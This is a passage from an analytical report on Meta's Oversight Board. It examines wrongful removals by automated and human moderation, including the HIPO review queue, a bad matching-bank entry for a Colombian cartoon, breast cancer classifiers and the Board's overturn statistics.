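| Subject | Posted | What made the post timely | Ruling published | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castillo | November 24, 2022 | Impeachment about two weeks later | June 27, 2023 | About seven months |
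| Harris and Walz | August 2024 | Election on November 5, 2024 | October 23, 2024 | Under three months |
| Murkomen | June 2025 | Protests and his speech that month | December 9, 2025 | Under six months |
| Iran | February 2026 | Violence in January 2026 | September 1, 2026 | About seven months |

Meta is very unlikely to have restored the post about Castillo before his impeachment, given the steps in an appeal. It restored the picture of Harris and Walz before the election, but possibly after most of the campaign. By the time a post is restored, its audience may have stopped looking for it, and if the vote has already taken place, readers can't consider the post before voting. A user who has lost one political post may also avoid writing another while the appeal is pending. In October 2026 the Oversight Board's co-chairs cited the Harris and Walz case when they warned that wrongful removals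 before elections could have an "irreversible chill" on political participation.

The Board explained the problem most fully in the Iranian ruling, where it wrote that much of the value of such footage comes in the hours and days after the events, so restoring it later does not fully serve the purposes for which Meta allows it. Journalists lose the chance to report on killings as they happen, and families lose help in identifying the dead. The argument applies less well to these two videos, because the users posted them several weeks after the dates in the captions. But the authorities had cut off the internet on January 8, which may explain the delay, and relatives could still have been searching in February.

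The public also loses less when the same information is available elsewhere. News outlets were already reporting Murkomen's speech, so removing two posts did not hide it from Kenyans, though it stopped two people from taking part in the discussion. Footage from inside an Iranian hospital is much harder to replace during an internet shutdown. It also keeps some of its value as evidence if Meta restores it months later, whereas a joke about two candidates loses most of its point after the election.

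Sometimes even a quick correction comes too late. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action meant to encourage early voting. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that the account disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of the events, and that its administrators could not get back in for several hours. This example does not come from a summary decision; Meta itself said that its "automated protections" had wrongly taken down the account.

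## What the Board has concluded and what Meta has changed

The Board uses summary decisions to repeat recommendations from earlier standard decisions and to record Meta's progress on each. In *Syria Protest*, for example, the Board again asked Meta to give HIPO more reviewers across languages, and Meta had reported progress on this. The Board also repeated its recommendation to evaluate automated moderation under the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, which Meta had declined. In its decision on the Taliban cartoon, the Board repeated earlier recommendations on news reporting, HIPO's ranking of posts, and satire.

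Each time the Board repeats a recommendation, it adds an example of a continuing problem, but it does not show that the recommended change would have prevented the mistake, because it often does not say what caused the mistake. The clearest findings about causes come from standard decisions, in which the Board can question Meta at length. The three recommendations traced below, on HIPO, matching banks and breast cancer posts, all began in standard decisions.

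### More reviewers for likely mistakes

The call for more HIPO reviewers comes from the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022). In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted a report on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for women and girls. Another user started a complaint about the post but never finished it. The unfinished complaint still triggered a classifier, which sent the post to a human reviewer. The reviewer removed it as praise of the Taliban, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. Meta also barred the page's administrator from creating public posts for three days.

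HIPO exists to catch such mistakes. Software ranks its queue of suspect removals by how sensitive the topic is, how likely a mistake is, how many people would probably see the post, and who posted it. Reviewers then work down the queue as far as time allows.

No reviewer reached the newspaper's post, which had a lower priority score than other posts in the queue, perhaps because it had only about 300 views. Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers to HIPO, though Urdu has about 230 million speakers. Better ranking might have moved this post up, but with so few reviewers, another wrongly removed post could have gone unreviewed instead. Meta restored the post in February 2022, after the Board had selected the case.

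The Board asked Meta to increase HIPO's capacity in all languages and to review the ranking. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, described experiments in nine languages, including Urdu, Arabic and Burmese, that appeared to make HIPO more accurate. Meta planned to pool reviewers across its systems for preventing mistakes, and expected this to increase capacity "meaningfully". At the time, it was still only assessing whether the recommendation was feasible.

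The progress the Board noted in *Syria Protest* came later, but the Board did not say how many reviewers Meta had added. Meta's list of its work on recommendations in the second half of 2025 has no entry for HIPO capacity. Meta may consider the work finished, or may have stopped reporting on it.

### One cartoon in a matching bank

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how one human mistake can spread. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment with a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed the comment because the cartoon matched a copy that a reviewer had mistakenly added to a Media Matching Service bank for criminal organizations.

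When a reviewer marks an image for a bank, Meta converts it into a string of data, or hash. Software compares this hash with those of other images on the platform. Depending on the bank's settings, it can delete a match, cover it with a warning screen or, if the bank holds harmless images, leave it alone. It can check images as people upload them and scan older ones. The age of the Colombian comment suggests that Meta checked older posts against this bank.

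Because of one wrong decision about the cartoon, the software removed every copy it found. The Board confirmed that 215 users appealed against these removals and 210 of them (98 percent) succeeded. But each successful appeal restored only one post. The cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies.

All 215 appeals concerned the same harmless picture, so the five that failed should have succeeded too. The user in the Board's case was presumably among those five, since Meta had rejected their appeal, this time citing its Violence and Incitement policy.

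The figure of 215 covers only appeals, and Meta removed the cartoon more often than that. Meta gave the Board the total but barred it from publishing the number, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many wrongful removals the mistake caused. The Board writes in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that a bad entry can affect "thousands or even millions" of posts, but this describes what the banks could do, not how often Meta removed the cartoon.

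Meta had safeguards against this kind of mistake. Under a process called Dynamic Multi-Review, two reviewers had to agree before an image entered such a bank, so either both made the same mistake or the process failed in some other way. Meta also had software that looked for banked images with many successful appeals. The software alerted Meta's engineers to the cartoon, but Meta had still not removed it from the bank when the Board raised the case a month later.

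Before the ruling, the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in a comment on the case that Meta published little about these banks (CDT, 2022). CDT could not tell, for instance, whether they included hashes from a database that technology companies share to find terrorist material. The Board learned much more by asking Meta 26 questions. Meta answered 24 in full and two in part, including one about error rates.

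The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that attract many successful appeals, to limit the time it takes to remove bad entries, and to publish error rates for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta accepts the first two only in part. Some Meta teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, until reviewers have checked the image again. This could have stopped the removals of the cartoon long before the 210th successful appeal, unless the bank had already removed most copies in one scan. Meta would not set a single deadline for removing bad entries from all its banks.

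Meta also refused to publish the error rates in the form the Board wanted. It argued that figures for the banks alone would mislead people, because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. That is a fair point about how to read the figures, but Meta could publish them with an explanation. Moreover, in the Colombian case the later step corrected individual posts but left the source of the mistake in place.

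According to the Board's five-year review, Meta has since set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced detection of "spikes" in wrongful removals. In its list for late 2025, Meta marks the recommendation on time limits as complete but only partly implemented. By then, the Board had asked for similar alerts for symbols linked to dangerous groups, which could also cause many wrongful removals at once. Meta was still considering that request.

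### Breast cancer posts

The third recommendation comes from the Board's January 2021 ruling on the post about breast cancer symptoms. Meta allows such images, but its automated systems were removing them as nudity. The Board asked Meta to improve how it detects images with text on them. Software that detects a bare breast but not the words around it cannot distinguish a guide to symptoms from a picture that breaks the rules.

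Meta updated its classifiers and built new ones. According to the Oversight Board, these changes prevented the automatic removal of 3,500 posts related to breast cancer over two 30-day periods in 2023, or about 58 a day. Unlike any single summary decision, this figure is direct evidence that a change to Meta's software protected legitimate posts.

The figure of 3,500 posts is an estimate. The error rate before or after the change cannot be calculated from it, because the Board does not say how many breast cancer posts Meta still removed wrongly. Human reviewers could also have removed some of the 3,500 posts later. Multiplying the figure to estimate a yearly total would be unreliable, because awareness campaigns may greatly change the number of posts from month to month.

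The Board's later summary ruling on fifteen breast cancer awareness posts shows that Meta was still making such mistakes after the new classifiers were in place.

In an undated table, the Oversight Board lists its recommendation on detection as implemented, with published proof. The Board records less success with other recommendations from the same case. Meta declined to guarantee that a person would review every appeal against an automated removal for nudity, but it reported progress on publishing the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers reverse.

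### How much of the Board's advice Meta has followed

By May 2024 the Board had made 266 recommendations. Its annual report for 2023 sorts them by what Meta had done:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 45 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 30 |
| Meta reports progress | 81 |
| Meta says it has done the work, or already did it, without published proof | 42 |
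| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 47 |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 16 |
| Awaiting a first response | 5 |

The Board's 2024 figures show proof that Meta had fully or partly implemented 75 of 266 recommendations, or 28 percent. In its five-year review, however, the Board credits Meta with implementing 75 percent of more than 300. Meta may have implemented many more in between, but a looser definition of implementation probably explains much of the difference. If the 2024 figures also counted reported progress and work without published proof, the total would be 198, or 74 percent.

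The Board also pushes Meta to remove more content, so following its advice does not always reduce wrongful removals. In a decision about speech on immigration, the Board recommended that Meta treat an unclear attack as aimed at a whole protected group unless the user says otherwise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that this "guarantees significant overenforcement" against political and social speech. Its criticism does not apply to the three recommendations above.

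### Meta's promise of fewer mistakes

In January 2025 Meta promised to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It also began to rely less on automated detection and more on user reports. Software should therefore remove fewer posts wrongly, but harmful posts may stay up until someone reports them, and sometimes long afterwards, as the post comparing a woman to a truck did. Reports can also trigger automated checks, as the unfinished report about the Indian newspaper did.

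*H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes two main changes Meta made to address over-enforcement. Meta invested further in Dynamic Multi-Review, the same kind of safeguard that had failed to keep the Colombian cartoon out of a bank of images for automatic removal. It also let people remove a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short lesson on the rules. More than 7.1 million Facebook users were eligible over three months, and 80 percent of those who started the lesson finished it. The lesson spares many people a penalty, but these figures do not measure Meta's mistakes, since people can take it whether or not Meta was right to remove their post.

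*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) contains little about over-enforcement, but the accompanying list is more informative. There, Meta announces the first version of a system for measuring how accurately it enforces its rules, but gives no results. The company also planned to spend more of 2026 identifying in advance accounts likely to face wrongful enforcement during politically sensitive events.

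The No Kings account, whose suspension Meta blamed on its automated systems, fits that description. Three days after the suspension, on October 20, 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs issued a statement about it and about restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. They described the restrictions in Brazil as technical and as the result of enforcing the fraud policies too widely, and said expert reviewers should have handled them.

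The co-chairs asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a program that gives important accounts an extra human review before Meta acts against them. The Indian newspaper lost this protection after an update to the program, and Meta later removed its post. The co-chairs also noted that Meta publishes figures on its activity during elections, such as the number of accounts it removes, but has no public measures of how well its enforcement works.

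The statement also calls for automated tools that consider political context. It cites the Harris and Walz decision, but the Board never established whether software removed the picture, so the decision supports the general concern about elections better than the specific concern about automation. The two newer mistakes affected whole accounts, and better recognition of satire would not have prevented either.

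### Objections to summary decisions

Very few users get a ruling. When the Board announced the new procedure in 2023, Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* said the Board was unlikely to review anything close to all its cases, which had numbered 193,137 in the previous quarter. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Supreme Court Receives an Appeal Every 24 Seconds* put the 2022 total at nearly 1.3 million.

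The Board answers that the cases it selects often reflect problems facing many people. Decisions in these cases can help many people when Meta corrects the source of the mistake. After the Colombian case, the company restored all the other copies of the cartoon, and after the Cabral ruling it changed how it treats posts about him. When Meta restores only the one post, the decision helps one person, and others can benefit only if publicity or a repeated recommendation later leads to a change.

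Another complaint is that Meta admits its mistakes only when the Board points them out. This is true of every summary decision by definition, but it is too harsh a description of Meta's appeals in general, because the Board sees only cases in which the ordinary appeal has failed. Most users who appealed over the Colombian cartoon won without the Board's help. The more serious problem is that Meta's own systems had flagged both the cartoon and the newspaper's post as possible mistakes before the Board became involved, but Meta lacked the reviewers to check one and failed to act in time on the other.

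Critics can also fairly say that the rulings lack detail. The decision on the Taliban cartoon gives no cause for the removal, whereas the full inquiry into the Colombian cartoon found the bad bank entry and the neglected alert. The Board created the shorter form to publish more cases faster. Short rulings can still be useful, as when Meta considered the Peru decision in a later case. Full inquiries do not always find the cause, either. In the Indian newspaper case, Meta could not explain why two reviewers had made the same mistake, because it does not require moderators to record their reasons.

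Summary decisions also raise the rate at which the Board appears to overrule Meta. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* gives an overturn rate of around 90 percent for all 2023 cases, including summary decisions. For the second half of that year, the Board reported 82 percent without saying which decisions it had counted.

The Board appears to have left its summary decisions out of the published 82 percent overturn rate. It issued 43 decisions in those six months, 26 of them summary. Overturning 14 of the other 17 gives 82 percent when rounded, but no number out of all 43 does, because 35 gives 81 percent and 36 gives 84.

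| Period | Rate with summary decisions | Rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No summary decisions yet | 75 percent of 12 cases, as Gizmodo reported |
| 2023 | Around 90 percent, published | About 80 percent, estimated |
| July to December 2023 | 93 percent, estimated | 82 percent, apparently the published figure |

On this reading, the Board's two published rates for 2023 cannot be compared directly, and the rise from 75 percent in 2022 to around 90 percent in 2023 comes mostly from the new type of decision. In cases that went to a standard or expedited ruling, the rate rose only slightly, and there were too few cases to conclude much from the change.

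The Oversight Board's online list marks the summary decision on the comment mocking a wheelchair user as "Overturned", although Meta had already reversed its own decision. The mistakes in summary decisions were still real, and the Board publishes how many decisions of each type it issues, so readers can correct for this if they know they need to.
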